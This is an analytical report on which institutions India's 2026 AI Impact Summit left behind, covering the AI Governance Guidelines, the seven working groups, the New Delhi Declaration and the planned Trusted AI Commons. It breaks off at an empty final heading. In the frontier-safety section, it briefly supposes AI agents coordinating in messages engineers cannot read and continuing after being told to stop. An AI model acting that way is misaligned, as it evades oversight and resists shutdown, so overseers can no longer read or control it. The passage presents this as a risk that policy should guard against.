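# What the 2026 AI Impact Summit Left Behind in India's Own Institutions

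## India's AI institutions before the summit, and how to judge what lasted

India hosted the AI Impact Summit, an international meeting on artificial intelligence, in New Delhi from 16 to 20 February 2026. It was the fourth summit in a series and the first in the Global South (the developing countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America). India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) organised it, and seven international working groups prepared its outputs. According to Carnegie India (2025), a New Delhi think tank that ran one of the preparatory conferences, the organisers engaged with more than 500 organisations during the preparations.

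All this produced many announcements, which are easy to mistake for institutions. India also had an AI policy before the summit, including a list of new bodies it planned to create, so a body that appeared in the spring of 2026 may have had little to do with the summit. Working out what the summit added requires knowing what India had in 2025.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The first summit in the series, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, had a narrow subject. According to *India Prepares for February 2026 AI Impact Summit*, a feature from the Indian defence research institute MP-IDSA, Britain called it out of two worries: that people would misuse advanced AI, for example to develop chemical or biological weapons, and that humans would lose control of AI systems. At Bletchley, AI companies agreed to give government agencies early access to their models for safety testing. Britain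 also turned a temporary taskforce into a permanent testing body, the UK AI Safety Institute.

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies signed voluntary safety commitments, with no penalty for breaking them. Ten countries and the European Union agreed to link their AI safety institutes in a network, but India was not among the founders. The Korean hosts also put innovation and inclusion on the agenda, and MP-IDSA considers the criticism that this blurred the focus on risk fair.

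French President Emmanuel Macron and Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi co-chaired the Paris summit of 10–11 February 2025. It focused on economic opportunity, and its closing statement gave AI safety only weak recognition. The United States and Britain declined to sign it. Modi argued at the summit that governing AI had to mean more than managing risk, and that poorer countries needed fair access to the technology.

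So New Delhi completed a shift that others had started. "Impact" meant measurable results in ordinary use, and Carnegie India describes the aim as making AI work for teachers, farmers and health workers. The organisers arranged the programme under three principles, or sutras (People, Planet, Progress), and named the working groups chakras, after the energy centres of the body in Indian tradition. *Seven Chakras of the India–AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), a backgrounder from the government's Press Information Bureau, lists seven groups, whose subjects include skills, social inclusion, science and energy efficiency. One group, on "safe and trusted AI", focused on safety.

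The change of subject broadened participation. Carnegie India counts 27 participating countries in 2023 and over a hundred in 2025. Eighty-eight signed the New Delhi Declaration, the non-binding closing statement, according to Research ICT Africa's *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda*. Although sympathetic to the new agenda, the African policy institute found the declaration's governance commitments "minimal and operationally thin".

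### Who made AI policy in India in 2025

No single Indian body regulated AI. MeitY was the nodal ministry, with overall responsibility for adoption and regulation, but sector regulators such as the Reserve Bank of India in banking and the Securities and Exchange Board in the markets kept authority over their own sectors. CERT-In, the national computer emergency team, dealt with cyber incidents. The department for industry and internal trade had its own committee on whether developers could train AI on copyrighted work. NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, and the office of the Principal Scientific Adviser had advisory roles.

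MeitY's real weight came from the IndiaAI Mission, a government programme that pays for the things AI developers need. Ravindran, Singh, Ghosh and colleagues' *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), the national framework that MeitY released that November, gives the state of the mission on 31 August 2025:

- Computing power: more than 38,000 GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models, at subsidised rates for startups and researchers.
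- Data: a platform called AIKosh with 1,500 datasets and 217 models.
- Indian models: support for four startups, covering up to a quarter of their computing costs, with 40% of the money as grants and 60% in exchange for equity.
- Applications: 30 prototypes for particular sectors.

The mission also supported students, including 500 doctoral fellows, and helped startups abroad. Its safety arm had chosen 13 research projects on topics such as bias and transparency, and was to house the IndiaAI Safety Institute. The Guidelines describe the institute as "recently established", but three months later the Press Information Bureau was still describing it as something India "is establishing".

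Most of this was running well before the summit opened. AIKosh had grown to over 7,400 datasets by 8 February 2026, eight days before the first session. Growth in the mission's totals after February is therefore poor evidence of the summit's effect.

### The AI Governance Guidelines of November 2025

The Guidelines took about two years to make. In 2023 the government formed an advisory group on AI under Ajay Kumar Sood, the Principal Scientific Adviser, and the group assigned governance to a subcommittee. The subcommittee published a draft for comment on 6 January 2025, according to ICAI, the professional body of India's chartered accountants. The draft received more than 2,500 responses. In July 2025 MeitY set up a second committee to review them, chaired by Balaraman Ravindran, a professor at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras. Its members included MeitY and IndiaAI officials, Debjani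 Ghosh of NITI Aayog (who also led one of the summit's working groups), a technology lawyer, a Microsoft researcher and a co-founder of the software think tank iSPIRT.

What they wrote is non-binding and leans towards permission. One of its seven principles, "Innovation over Restraint", gives responsible innovation priority over caution when other things are equal. Existing laws and sector regulators were to handle most harms, with voluntary commitments from companies on top. On institutions the committee made three proposals:

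- an AI Governance Group, small and permanent, with the Principal Scientific Adviser as chair, to coordinate ministries and regulators;
- a Technology and Policy Expert Committee (TPEC) to advise that group;
- adequate resources for the safety institute.

The committee listed creating the two new bodies among its short-term tasks. The government set up both in April 2026 and named the first the AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG).

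Sood unveiled the Guidelines on 5 November 2025, as the Press Information Bureau's release of that afternoon records (*MeitY Unveils India AI Governance Guidelines under IndiaAI Mission* (2025)). The bureau's backgrounder of 15 February 2026, *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), wrongly describes them as "releasing in AI Impact Summit 2026". Anyone who relies on the backgrounder will conclude that the summit produced the plan for the AIGEG and TPEC, when the plan was already over three months old and drafting had begun before the Paris summit.

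The summit may still have had some influence. The November release presents the launch as a milestone "ahead of" the summit, and a government about to host a hundred countries has an obvious reason to want a finished framework, but that would explain only the timing. The February backgrounder still lists the two bodies as recommendations, so as far as the public record shows, neither existed on the eve of the summit.

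On 16 December, S. Krishnan, MeitY's most senior civil servant, told an industry meeting that he would avoid new AI law unless "absolutely necessary" (PTI, *Govt prefers existing laws over new regulations to govern AI*, 2025). Three days later Jitin Prasada, the junior minister, formally told the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of parliament, that India did not need a "horizontal" AI law, one statute covering every sector, "at this stage" (Press Information Bureau, *India AI Governance Guidelines do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI*, 2025). The Guidelines also did not create statutory audits, appeals or oversight bodies.

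That position held until the autumn of 2026. On 8 October Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister in charge of MeitY, promised a consultation paper on AI regulation within a month, focused on AI safety and deepfakes (IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026)). On 23 October he went further, saying that the risks had crossed a "threshold" that called for legislation (Hindustan Times' *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law* (2026)). He did not explain what had prompted the change (EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026)). By 6 December the paper was late, which MeitY attributed to developments in advanced AI models (Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026)). The minister changed his mind eight months after the summit, so many other things could have caused it.

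### What frontier safety means

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Frontier safety is work on the severe harm these models could cause.

A sufficiently capable AI model could help a person with no laboratory training make a chemical weapon by planning the work and correcting mistakes. Frontier safety here means finding out before release whether a model can give that help, and preventing it. In another case, a utility might let a group of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, manage the software of a power grid. The agents might start coordinating in messages the engineers cannot read, and carry on after the engineers tell them to stop. Ravindran's committee warned of something close to this in the Guidelines, which mention covert protocols between AI systems and "disruptive loss of control". The committee proposed human approval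 at critical points, audit trails and, where events move too fast for people, automatic circuit breakers.

Bias and deepfakes already hurt identifiable people, and a regulator can count the cases. Neither a hiring tool that rejects applicants on bad data nor a fake sexual video of a real woman requires a frontier model. Frontier risks depend on what the newest models can do, and a regulator who waits for a record of harm may act too late. The complaint about access is that people have too little AI, such as too few chips or no model that works in their language.

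This fits poorly with the Guidelines' method. The committee wanted India's risk framework to be based on empirical evidence of harm, and advised regulators to prioritize "real and present harm" or threats to life and livelihood. That approach works well for deepfakes but badly for rare catastrophes. Yet the committee's list of six kinds of risk also included loss of control and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Frontier concerns were therefore part of Indian policy before the summit, though only as a line in a non-binding document.

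Two serious arguments support leaving it at that. Research ICT Africa objects that global safety debates dwell on frontier risks and ignore harms that are already happening, such as targeted hate, discrimination and damage to elections. MP-IDSA worries that rich countries could use the language of "safe" and "responsible" AI to deny developing countries the best models. These arguments concern priorities and motives, and neither gives a reason to think the severe risks are small. A country that uses foreign frontier models is exposed to those risks whoever sets the agenda.

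When an Indian body has "safety" in its name, the word usually covers bias, privacy and deepfakes. The name therefore doesn't show whether anyone there works on severe risks, which is what matters.

### Four tests for what lasted

The same four questions apply to every body, partnership and fund that people credit to the summit.

1. Is there a founding order or a signed agreement?
2. Are there staff and money?
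3. Is there dated activity after February 2026?
4. Was it already planned before the summit?

An order or agreement shows who belongs to a body and what their duties to it are. Ministries do not have to publish every order, so failing to find one is weaker evidence than finding one. A budget line or a paid post is better evidence of funding than a sum announced by a minister, which is only a promise. Evidence of activity has to come from the body's own work, such as a meeting with minutes or a published test, and a website that is still online is not enough.

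Asking whether a body was already planned helps show how much credit the summit deserves. A body that officials planned in 2025 is just as real, but the summit gets less of the credit, perhaps only for speeding it up or bringing in a foreign partner. India's rules on deepfakes and other synthetic content, for example, took effect on 20 February 2026, the summit's last day, and were the country's first binding obligations specific to AI, according to *AI laws and regulation in India*, a guide by the law firm CMS. MP-IDSA's feature, from before the summit, already mentions a draft amendment to require labels on AI-generated content.

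An invented case shows how the answers combine. A university announces a Kaveri Centre for Hospital AI at the summit and signs an agreement with a foreign partner the same day. The university promises the centre 40 crore rupees (400 million), but the money is in no budget, and the staff consists of one professor and two borrowed doctoral students. In August the centre publishes a test of a tuberculosis-screening tool. The university's plan for 2024 turns out to have included the centre, but not the partner. The Kaveri Centre is therefore real and still working, though on a very small scale and not on frontier safety. The 40 crore does not count until someone pays it. The summit deserves credit for the foreign partnership but not for the centre itself.

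### Timeline

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 10–11 February 2025 | AI Action Summit, Paris |
| July 2025 | MeitY forms the drafting committee for the Guidelines |
| 5 November 2025 | MeitY releases the AI Governance Guidelines |
| 19 December 2025 | Government tells parliament that no horizontal AI law is needed "at this stage" |
| 16–20 February 2026 | AI Impact Summit, New Delhi |
| 20 February 2026 | Rules on synthetic content take effect |
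| April 2026 | Government constitutes the AIGEG and TPEC |
| 8 October 2026 | Vaishnaw promises a consultation paper within a month |
| 23 October 2026 | Vaishnaw says AI's risks now call for a law |
| 6 December 2026 | Hindustan Times reports that the paper is delayed |

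## The seven working groups and what became of their outputs

The working groups drafted most of what governments endorsed in New Delhi. Each had an Indian chair and one or two foreign co-chairs, and each had to deliver something for the summit. Some wrote principles or a playbook. Others proposed a platform or a network, which somebody has to run after the summit, and it is hard to find anyone in India who was doing so later in 2026.

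### How a draft became an output

The groups worked from October 2025 to January 2026, according to Sunil Abraham's *India AI Impact Summit 2026*, a page on a personal website. MeitY ran them through a summit secretariat. The Government of India's *Administrative Circular for the 1st Virtual Meeting* (2025) shows how one group, on democratizing AI resources, got started. The secretariat invited governments and international organisations to a 90-minute video call on 6 November 2025. The agenda gave the hosts half an hour for a welcome and presentations on the summit, the group's priorities and its deliverables, and left 55 minutes for open discussion. Participants then had a week to send written comments on an "issue note", a short background paper that India had sent with the invitation. The note ended with three broad questions, such as how countries might pool computing infrastructure.

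India therefore wrote the first paper and proposed the deliverables before anyone else had spoken. The group's chair, Saurabh Garg, describes a more open process in *Can AI Resources Be Democratized?*, a Carnegie India podcast (Singh and Garg 2026). He says the agenda was "bottom-up" and grew out of consultations and bilateral talks, with more than 30 countries in the group. Both accounts could be right, since the issue note was general enough to leave much undecided.

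The next step was a "zero draft", a first text for others to amend. Carnegie Endowment's *Global Technology Summit Innovation Dialogue 2025 Report* describes outside discussions meant to inform these drafts. Each group then held a hybrid meeting in an Indian city, usually alongside a public conference. Press Information Bureau's *Conclave on AI for Science Sets the Agenda* (2026) records that the science group, for example, met behind closed doors at the end of a day of speeches at IIT Bombay. An outcome document followed. Kavita Bhatia, the IndiaAI Mission's chief operating officer, told the interviewers Dua and Kumar that these documents would feed into the final declaration.

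Officials had nearly finished that declaration before the summit opened. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) is a revised draft sent to EU governments on 10 February, before leaders and ministers met on 19 February. The final text differs from it only in copy-editing and the list of names.

Governments could endorse the declaration without endorsing individual groups' documents, so each output has its own number of endorsers. Most of the published numbers come from Kulkarni's article *From Dialogue to Deployment* (2026) in the pro-government weekly *Organiser*.

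| Working group | Indian chair | Foreign co-chairs | Hybrid meeting | Main outputs (endorsers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human Capital | T. G. Sitharam, former head of the technical education council | Philippines, Rwanda | Guwahati, 5–6 January 2026 | Skilling principles (24); work-transition playbook (no figure) |
| Inclusion for Social Empowerment | Rajesh Aggarwal, disability department | Switzerland, Nigeria | Hyderabad, 16 January 2026 | Inclusion alliance (no figure) |
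| Safe and Trusted AI | Balaraman Ravindran, IIT Madras | Brazil, Japan | Chennai, 10–11 December 2025 | Trusted AI Commons (no figure); governance guidance note (22) |
| Science | Abhay Karandikar, Department of Science and Technology | Singapore, Canada | Mumbai, 8 January 2026 | International Network of AI for Science Institutions (no figure) |
| Resilience, Innovation and Efficiency | Pankaj Agarwal, Ministry of Power | France | Bengaluru, 20 January 2026 | Resilience principles (22); infrastructure playbook (no figure) |
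| Democratizing AI Resources | Saurabh Garg, Ministry of Statistics | Egypt, Kenya | Bhubaneswar, 18 December 2025 | Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI (22 or 25); MAITRI platform (no figure) |
| Economic Growth and Social Good | Debjani Ghosh, NITI Aayog | Netherlands, Indonesia | Lucknow, 12 January 2026 | Global AI Impact Commons (no figure) |

Some entries are less certain. Abraham lists Ajay Kumar Sood, the Principal Scientific Adviser, as chair of the science group, but the government's release on that group's meeting names Karandikar. The same release mentions a Rajesh Aggarwal who was chief secretary of Maharashtra by 8 January. If he is the Rajesh Aggarwal from the disability department, he had left it before the inclusion group met. Digital India's *AI Impact Summit Working Group Meeting in Hyderabad* and NeGD's *AI Impact Summit Working Group Meeting in Bengaluru* give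 the city and date but not the group, which comes from Abraham's schedule.

None of the seven chairs worked at MeitY. Four were the top civil servants of other departments and had full-time jobs to return to. Press Information Bureau's *Guwahati to Host Human Capital Working Group Meeting* (2026) calls Sitharam a former chairman of the council, so he had already left the post that qualified him. Because MeitY had the secretariat while the subject matter belonged to the chairs' departments, it was unclear who would look after an output once the summit was over.

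### The outputs and who looks after them

On 27 March, five weeks after the summit, a MeitY director and an IndiaAI policy manager went through the outcomes on a government YouTube programme. MeitY's National e-Governance Division (NeGD) issued a press release about the programme, *‘Ask Our Experts’ Showcases Key Outcomes of India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), which describes the Commons, the Charter and the science network but names no owner, budget or timetable for any of them.

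The **Global AI Impact Commons** got furthest of the working groups' outputs. Before the summit, Abhishek Singh, the IndiaAI Mission's chief executive, described it as "a repository of use cases", The Decoder's *At New Delhi summit India pushes for a global AI commons* reports, though the name suggests shared computers or models. According to Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, a collection of essays from Carnegie India, every entry covers an AI project already in use and follows a standard format that lists its results, its partners, and the technology, money and staff another country would need to copy it. One entry covers Adalat AI, a system used in Indian courtrooms, and attributes its chances of spreading to modest costs and a legal tradition that India shares with several African countries, where pilots are under way.

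A court administrator could make good use of that. But the format favours successes, and a ministry deciding what to buy also needs to know about failures. The essay recommends adding them, such as projects that harmed users or were shut down.

The essay also warns that the Commons could become an unreliable archive without constant curation, a permanent institutional home and stable funding. Carnegie India was a partner of the working group and contributed to the Commons, so the essay's failure to mention an existing home is fairly good evidence that there was none at the end of April. No Indian secretariat, budget line or meeting for the Commons has been publicly visible since then.

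NITI Aayog is an obvious candidate to own the Commons. Its Frontier Tech Repository documents more than 200 projects and records much the same information as the Commons on each: the problem, the technology, the partners, the measured result and how to replicate it. Debjani Ghosh, who chaired the working group, is the chief architect of NITI Aayog's Frontier Tech Hub. Merging the two collections would take little work and would give the Commons an owner, but there is no public evidence that anyone has done it.

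The **Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI** is a voluntary framework for wider access to computing power, datasets, models and skilled people, which the issue note calls foundational AI resources. The note suggested shared computing hubs and treating such resources as global public goods. Kulkarni says 22 countries signed the Charter, while Singh and colleagues, writing 25 days later, count 25 countries and international organisations. Three more may have joined in between, or Kulkarni may have left out the organisations.

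The same group proposed MAITRI, a platform to connect governments and researchers with computing, data and models so that each country does not have to start from scratch. Garg compares it to India's digital identity and payment systems, which the state created as shared layers for others to build on. He was still secretary of the statistics ministry when the podcast appeared on 15 May, so his ministry is the most likely owner of both outputs. But according to the episode notes, the real work "begins now", three months after the summit, and the notes include no budget or launch date.

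**International Network of AI for Science Institutions.** MDDI's *Minister Josephine Teo's Visit to India for India AI Impact Summit* (2026), a factsheet from Singapore's digital ministry, gives the fullest description of the network. It is virtual and uses an online platform to link universities, laboratories and companies that use AI in research. Its aims include sharing methods, pooling resources and helping members find research partners and funding. The ministry presents it as a "connective layer" over existing scientific cooperation. The factsheet gives no secretariat, budget or number of members. The Department of Science and Technology would be the natural Indian host, but there is no public sign of an Indian office, budget or later meeting for the network.

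**Skilling principles and work-transition playbook.** Twenty-four countries and international organisations endorsed the Voluntary Guiding Principles for Skilling and Reskilling in the Age of AI. The group also wrote an Equitable AI Transitions Playbook for governments whose workers must change jobs or learn new skills because of AI. The number of endorsers for the playbook is not available. Both are finished reference documents, so they can be useful without a secretariat. The test is whether an Indian training programme or labour department has adopted them, and there is no evidence yet either way.

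**Inclusion alliance.** Kulkarni calls the Alliance for Advancing Inclusion Through AI an "institutional anchor" for a subject that commercial interests tend to push aside. That description is generous. The declaration does not name the alliance and refers only to "the development of" a voluntary platform for exchanging knowledge, which suggests that the platform was unfinished when governments signed. MeitY's release of 27 March does not mention the alliance, and there is no public record of a member list, Indian secretariat, budget or later meeting. Switzerland, which co-chaired the group, will host the next summit in Geneva in 2027 and could revive the idea there, but that would not make it an Indian institution.

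**Resilience principles.** Twenty-two countries, including India, endorsed voluntary principles on energy- and water-efficient AI. The group added a playbook on infrastructure. In its March release, MeitY also mentions a Resilient AI Challenge, launched with France and UNESCO to encourage AI that uses few resources. A competition with named partners is more concrete than a set of principles, but MeitY gives no dates or prize money in the release.

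There is no evidence that India either kept any of the working groups on or formally closed them. IndiaAI's *AI for Economic Growth & Social Good Working Group*, the official page for Ghosh's group, still described the group's work in the future tense on 20 June and invited visitors to send ideas. The only meeting it listed was in Lucknow on 12 January. The secretariat had also told delegates to the November call that it would destroy their personal data once the summit was over. This is standard privacy practice, but it is also consistent with a secretariat that expected to close.

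### The New Delhi Declaration

Published counts of the declaration's endorsers vary because countries went on joining after the summit:

- On 21 February, when India released the text, there were 88 endorsers: 86 countries and two organisations, according to Business Today's *86 countries back India AI Impact Summit declaration* (2026).
- Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala then joined, which made 91, as Free Press Journal's *Global AI Cooperation Strengthens As 91 Nations Endorse New Delhi Declaration* reports.
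- By 31 May the official list from the Ministry of External Affairs (2026) had reached 92: ninety countries, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency.

The figure of 89 is probably the number of countries among the 91, since EnterpriseAM's *New Delhi Declaration* counts 89 nations plus two organisations. The figure of 88 is right for the release, and 92 is the latest official total.

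The declaration has a preamble, a section for each working group and a short conclusion. The governments mostly "take note of" the groups' outputs, a diplomatic phrase for acknowledging a document without approving it. They use it for the Charter, the Commons, the science network, the inclusion platform, the skilling principles and both playbooks. So signing the declaration did not mean endorsing the Charter, even though the notes to Garg's podcast describe the Charter as "adopted" in the declaration.

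Neither "safety" nor "risk" appears in the summit's declaration. By Singh and colleagues' count, the Bletchley declaration referred to AI safety 15 times, Seoul's 14 times and Paris's six times. The theme of the Indian group on "safe and trusted AI" became a section on "secure and trusted AI", which covers the security of AI systems in general terms and proposes no work on frontier safety.

The declaration contains no task, deadline or reporting duty for any signatory, including India, and it sets up no body to follow up. The government had planned it that way. On 3 December 2025, Jitin Prasada told the Lok Sabha, the lower house of parliament, that the summit was meant to produce recommendations, not immediate binding regulation (Press Information Bureau, 2025).

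The section on energy comes closest to a domestic commitment. In it, the signatories "recognize" that the resilience principles "would guide us" towards efficient AI systems, and India also endorsed the principles themselves. Singh and colleagues compare this with India's rules on data centres, whose capacity was expected to grow from about 1.5 gigawatts in 2025 to 9 gigawatts by 2030. In April 2026 India had no national policy on how companies build and run data centres. The environmental assessment rules did not explicitly cover them, and MeitY's 2023 efficiency guidelines carried no penalty, which left efficiency optional for the companies. MeitY had circulated a new draft policy in August 2025, but it seemed to be mainly about attracting investors.

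### Whether voluntary outputs suited India

Supporters of the voluntary approach point out that the United States and Britain, which did not sign in Paris, signed in New Delhi along with China and Russia. *The Big Picture*, an analysis by the consultancy The Asia Group, credits the non-binding form with making it easier for very different countries to join. American officials objected strongly at the summit to any global governance of AI, so the United States would almost certainly not have signed a binding text.

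A developing-country host also has less to bargain with. India could not pay poorer countries to comply with a treaty or put much pressure on richer ones. India would also have had to carry out any binding terms itself, while its government was telling parliament it did not want a general AI law.

But the Paris statement was voluntary too, and the United States and Britain still turned it down, so the lack of obligations cannot fully explain the support in New Delhi. Kulkarni's better explanation is that the hosts moved the subject from possible harms to possible benefits, which almost everyone favours. The Charter was also just as voluntary as the declaration, yet only about a quarter as many governments and organisations endorsed it. Some may not have had time to consider it, but the gap suggests that the declaration owed much of its broad support to how little it contained.

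Kulkarni also argues that frameworks like these are "necessary precursors to binding agreements". They might be, but the signatories did not agree to negotiate anything further or even to review progress.

Critics object that the working groups' outputs are not binding. They are right, and this matters most to the countries the summit was supposed to help, since a country with plenty of its own computing power loses nothing if the Charter is forgotten. A university in a poor country, for example, might want to train a medical model in a local language but be unable to afford the chips. The Charter supports its case in principle, but it does not oblige any government or company to supply the chips, and it gives the university nowhere to apply for them.

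Even so, these outputs lack an owner because nobody has paid for one, not because they are voluntary. The Bletchley declaration was also non-binding, and Britain still funded a permanent testing institute. India could give the Commons a permanent owner with a few curators and a line in NITI Aayog's budget, without needing any other government's consent. A binding declaration would have been far harder to get, and India would still have had to find the curators.

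South Centre's *Leading Global AI Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026), a policy brief from an organisation of developing countries, instead proposes connecting the summit's outcomes to two United Nations processes, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. That could give the outputs a regular place on an international agenda between summits, which they now lack. It would also bring them closer to the kind of global governance that the United States came to New Delhi to oppose. India would still need to decide which of its ministries was responsible.

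## The working group on safe and trusted AI

Only one of the seven groups focused on safety, so the case that the summit helped AI safety in India depends mostly on that group's work. The group produced a framework for the Trusted AI Commons, a planned online collection of tools for testing AI systems, and a guidance note for governments writing AI policy. Its chair, Balaraman Ravindran, had just led the committee behind India's AI Governance Guidelines. He heads the data science and AI department at IIT Madras, an engineering university in Chennai, and is the founding head of its Centre for Responsible AI (CeRAI).

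### The members and the Chennai conclave

Ravindran's co-chairs were Ambassador Garcia of Brazil and Yoichi Iida of Japan. The group's members were governments and international organisations, not companies, as Ravindran stressed on a Carnegie India podcast in June, *Did India's AI Summit Get Safety Right?* (Singh and Ravindran 2026). He recalled discussing wording and mechanisms with his co-chairs but never disagreeing about substance, because all three thought regulation should not hold back adoption. By his account, then, neither co-chair pressed for anything stricter.

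The size of the group is unclear. IIT Madras (2025) reports that Mohammad Safirulla, a MeitY director, spoke in Chennai of experts from 112 countries and international organisations, but he probably meant all seven groups together.

He was speaking at the conclave that CeRAI and the IndiaAI Mission held on 10 and 11 December 2025. T. R. B. Rajaa, Tamil Nadu's industries minister, opened it on the first evening, and Sriraam Natarajan of the University of Texas at Dallas gave the scientific keynote. The government's announcement, *IIT Madras and IndiaAI Mission to Host Global Conclave* (Press Information Bureau, 2025), lists fairness, accountability and misuse as the concerns behind the event.

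The working group met behind closed doors on the second day, while public panels ran in a nearby auditorium. The programme, CeRAI's *Conclave on Safe and Trusted AI* (2025), schedules two 85-minute roundtables, each with about twenty people in the room and others online. The morning roundtable covered governance while the panel discussed the Commons, and they swapped subjects after lunch. Anyone who attended both roundtables therefore missed both panels. The organisers had hoped to include people who work on frontier safety in the panels, and had tentatively listed speakers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (the renamed AI Safety Institute) and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The programme still marked the panellists as undecided, so those who came may have been different.

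The proposal was for a repository of datasets, benchmarks (standard tests for comparing AI systems), software tools, best practices and governance protocols. At that point, CeRAI still described the session as a way to explore whether anyone needed such a repository. Ten weeks later, the repository was one of the summit's official outcomes.

The Commons was modelled on MLCommons, an organisation that AI companies jointly fund to maintain benchmarks and test suites. Peter Mattson, the founder and president of MLCommons, gave a video keynote titled "AI Safety Commons". Ravindran cites MLCommons as proof that competitors will share testing tools, and says that Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia all supported the Indian idea. There is no public sign that MLCommons later gave the Commons software, staff or money.

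The organisers also used the name "AI Safety Commons" for their own project in Chennai. By February its name had changed to the Trusted AI Commons. Nobody has publicly explained the change, but it fits the declaration, which does not use the word "safety".

### What the Trusted AI Commons would hold

The fullest public account of the framework comes from CPPR, a think tank in Kochi. The Commons would hold benchmarks, tools for evaluating and auditing AI systems, methods for reducing bias, and frameworks for red-teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find out how it fails). It would be "federated", which normally means that tools stay with the organisations that made them and a central site links to them. Anyone could use it, but the designers meant it mainly for countries with little money and few specialists.

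Contributors would be volunteers. One way to contribute opened during the summit, when the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, invited developers and researchers worldwide to submit open-source testing tools by 31 March 2026. Its partners in the call included Mozilla, the French AI company Mistral, the UK AI Security Institute and the summit itself. The OECD would feature selected tools in its existing catalogue, and the submissions would also feed into the Commons. The OECD's *Summary statement of the GPAI Co Chairs* (2026), from the Global Partnership on AI, repeats the promise to contribute to the Commons.

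India would host a small secretariat, and an informal steering group would meet twice a year. CPPR mentions no reviewers, so it is much less clear who would check the contents. The OECD's selection provides some filtering, but a tool can work as its maker describes and still be useless for judging a chatbot in Odia, the main language of the state of Odisha. The steering group couldn't check hundreds of entries for such problems in two informal meetings a year.

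### A health department tests a chatbot

In a hypothetical case, Odisha's health department wants to offer pregnant women a chatbot that answers questions in Odia. A company has built one on top of a foreign model and says it is accurate. Before launch, the department wants to know whether the advice is right, and whether the chatbot recognises an emergency such as heavy bleeding and tells the woman to go to hospital. It also wants to know whether a user can prompt the chatbot to recommend a dangerous drug, and whether women who mix Odia with another language get worse answers.

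Today the department can hire a consultant or take the company's word. With a working Commons, an official could look for four things:

- a set of maternal health questions in Odia with answers that doctors have checked;
- a red-teaming script for medical chatbots;
- a bias test that asks the same question in several dialects;
- a form for recording failures after launch.

The official runs the questions and finds that the chatbot misses 12 of the 50 emergencies, so the department sends it back to the company. That would be a real gain for a few days' work. CPPR has this sort of gain in mind when it suggests that Nigeria or Tanzania could use shared benchmarks to check a system their government is about to buy.

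But there may be no Odia question set. The Commons has no money to commission new tools, so it can only collect what exists, and tests in smaller languages are scarce. Ravindran hopes the collection will make such gaps visible and that researchers will then fill them. One possible source of new tests is a research network that CeRAI and four partner organisations launched at the summit. According to Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South*, the network's first five projects include one on evaluating health information systems and one on multilingual benchmarks.

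The department would also have to decide how many missed emergencies are too many, and the Commons would not set a limit. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing AI Assurance and Civil Society Engagement Following India's AI Impact Summit* makes this objection to the whole approach. The nonprofit compares AI to a new house, which buyers trust because of building codes, licensed contractors and graded materials. Testing tools are one part of such a system, but AI still lacks most of the rest, including accredited auditors and a reliable way for outsiders to access the models they want to test. The Commons also would not require the department to test at all.

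For now the official could try the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*. An entry from 27 August 2026 describes a free toolkit that takes a team from listing risks through red-teaming to a documented decision on release. The toolkit links its evidence to an American risk framework and the European Union's AI Act, so an Indian official would have to work out how it relates to Indian rules.

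### What existed in December 2026

The best evidence on the state of the Commons is what Ravindran told Singh and Ravindran's listeners on 19 June, four months after the summit. He said that his team had started gathering resources and that an announcement would come "soon", but that the Commons had not received enough money to develop anything itself. He also said that "as I understand it" the site would be hosted in India, which is surprisingly tentative for the group's own chair. Civilsdaily's *Guardrails in AI growth to protect developing nations*, an exam-preparation site's digest of a newspaper article, says the IndiaAI Mission will manage the Commons. That is plausible, though the digest gets the year of the summit wrong.

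India had agreed to host the Commons, but by early December there was still no public sign of a launch, no visible site, no published budget and nothing for anyone to use. The Commons may have opened quietly, but that would not help much, because officials who have never heard of it need to be able to find it easily.

India's record with similar projects is mixed. Basu (2026), in *What India's Push for Global Digital Repositories Tells Us*, describes a habit of "repository diplomacy". During its G20 presidency in 2023, India offered to host a global collection of digital public infrastructure projects, and at the United Nations it has pushed for a portal on cybersecurity cooperation. Basu finds the results modest so far. He explains the habit by arguing that a repository earns India goodwill in the developing world without making it take sides between the United States, China and Russia.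 That would also explain why launching a repository matters more to the government than filling it. Still, the G20 repository opened and MeitY maintains it, so the ministry can run this kind of site if it wants to.

The Trusted AI Commons and the Global AI Impact Commons are separate projects, but they are easy to confuse, and Basu treats them as one. Only the Global AI Impact Commons, a collection of AI projects already in use, has a public website.

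### The guidance note

The group wrote its guidance note for officials drafting a national AI policy, especially in developing countries. The note lists the issues a policy should address and leaves each government to decide how. These issues include both regulation and what Ravindran calls enablement, such as training people and providing computing power. He says the group did not go further because "almost none" of the note's supporters would have endorsed it if it had told countries what to do.

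The note borrowed principles from India's earlier Guidelines, along with some of the mechanisms they propose, such as self-regulation, voluntary commitments and AI incident reporting. It therefore gave Indian ministries little they did not already have. Ravindran suggests treating the Guidelines as an example of how a country might turn the note into national policy, although they predate it. Any value the note has is to other countries, and it is not publicly known whether any government has used it.

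Accounts differ on what 22 countries endorsed. Carnegie India and Kulkarni say it was the guidance note. CPPR says it was the Commons, which it says UNICEF also endorsed, and names Brazil, Canada, France, Japan, Nigeria, Singapore and Britain among the countries. The United States did not take part. One endorsement may have covered both documents. IndiaAI's *Key Outcomes* lists them separately, but the Ministry of External Affairs' official text of the declaration mentions the Commons and then "its voluntary guidance note", as if the two belonged together.

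### Ravindran's defence of the summit

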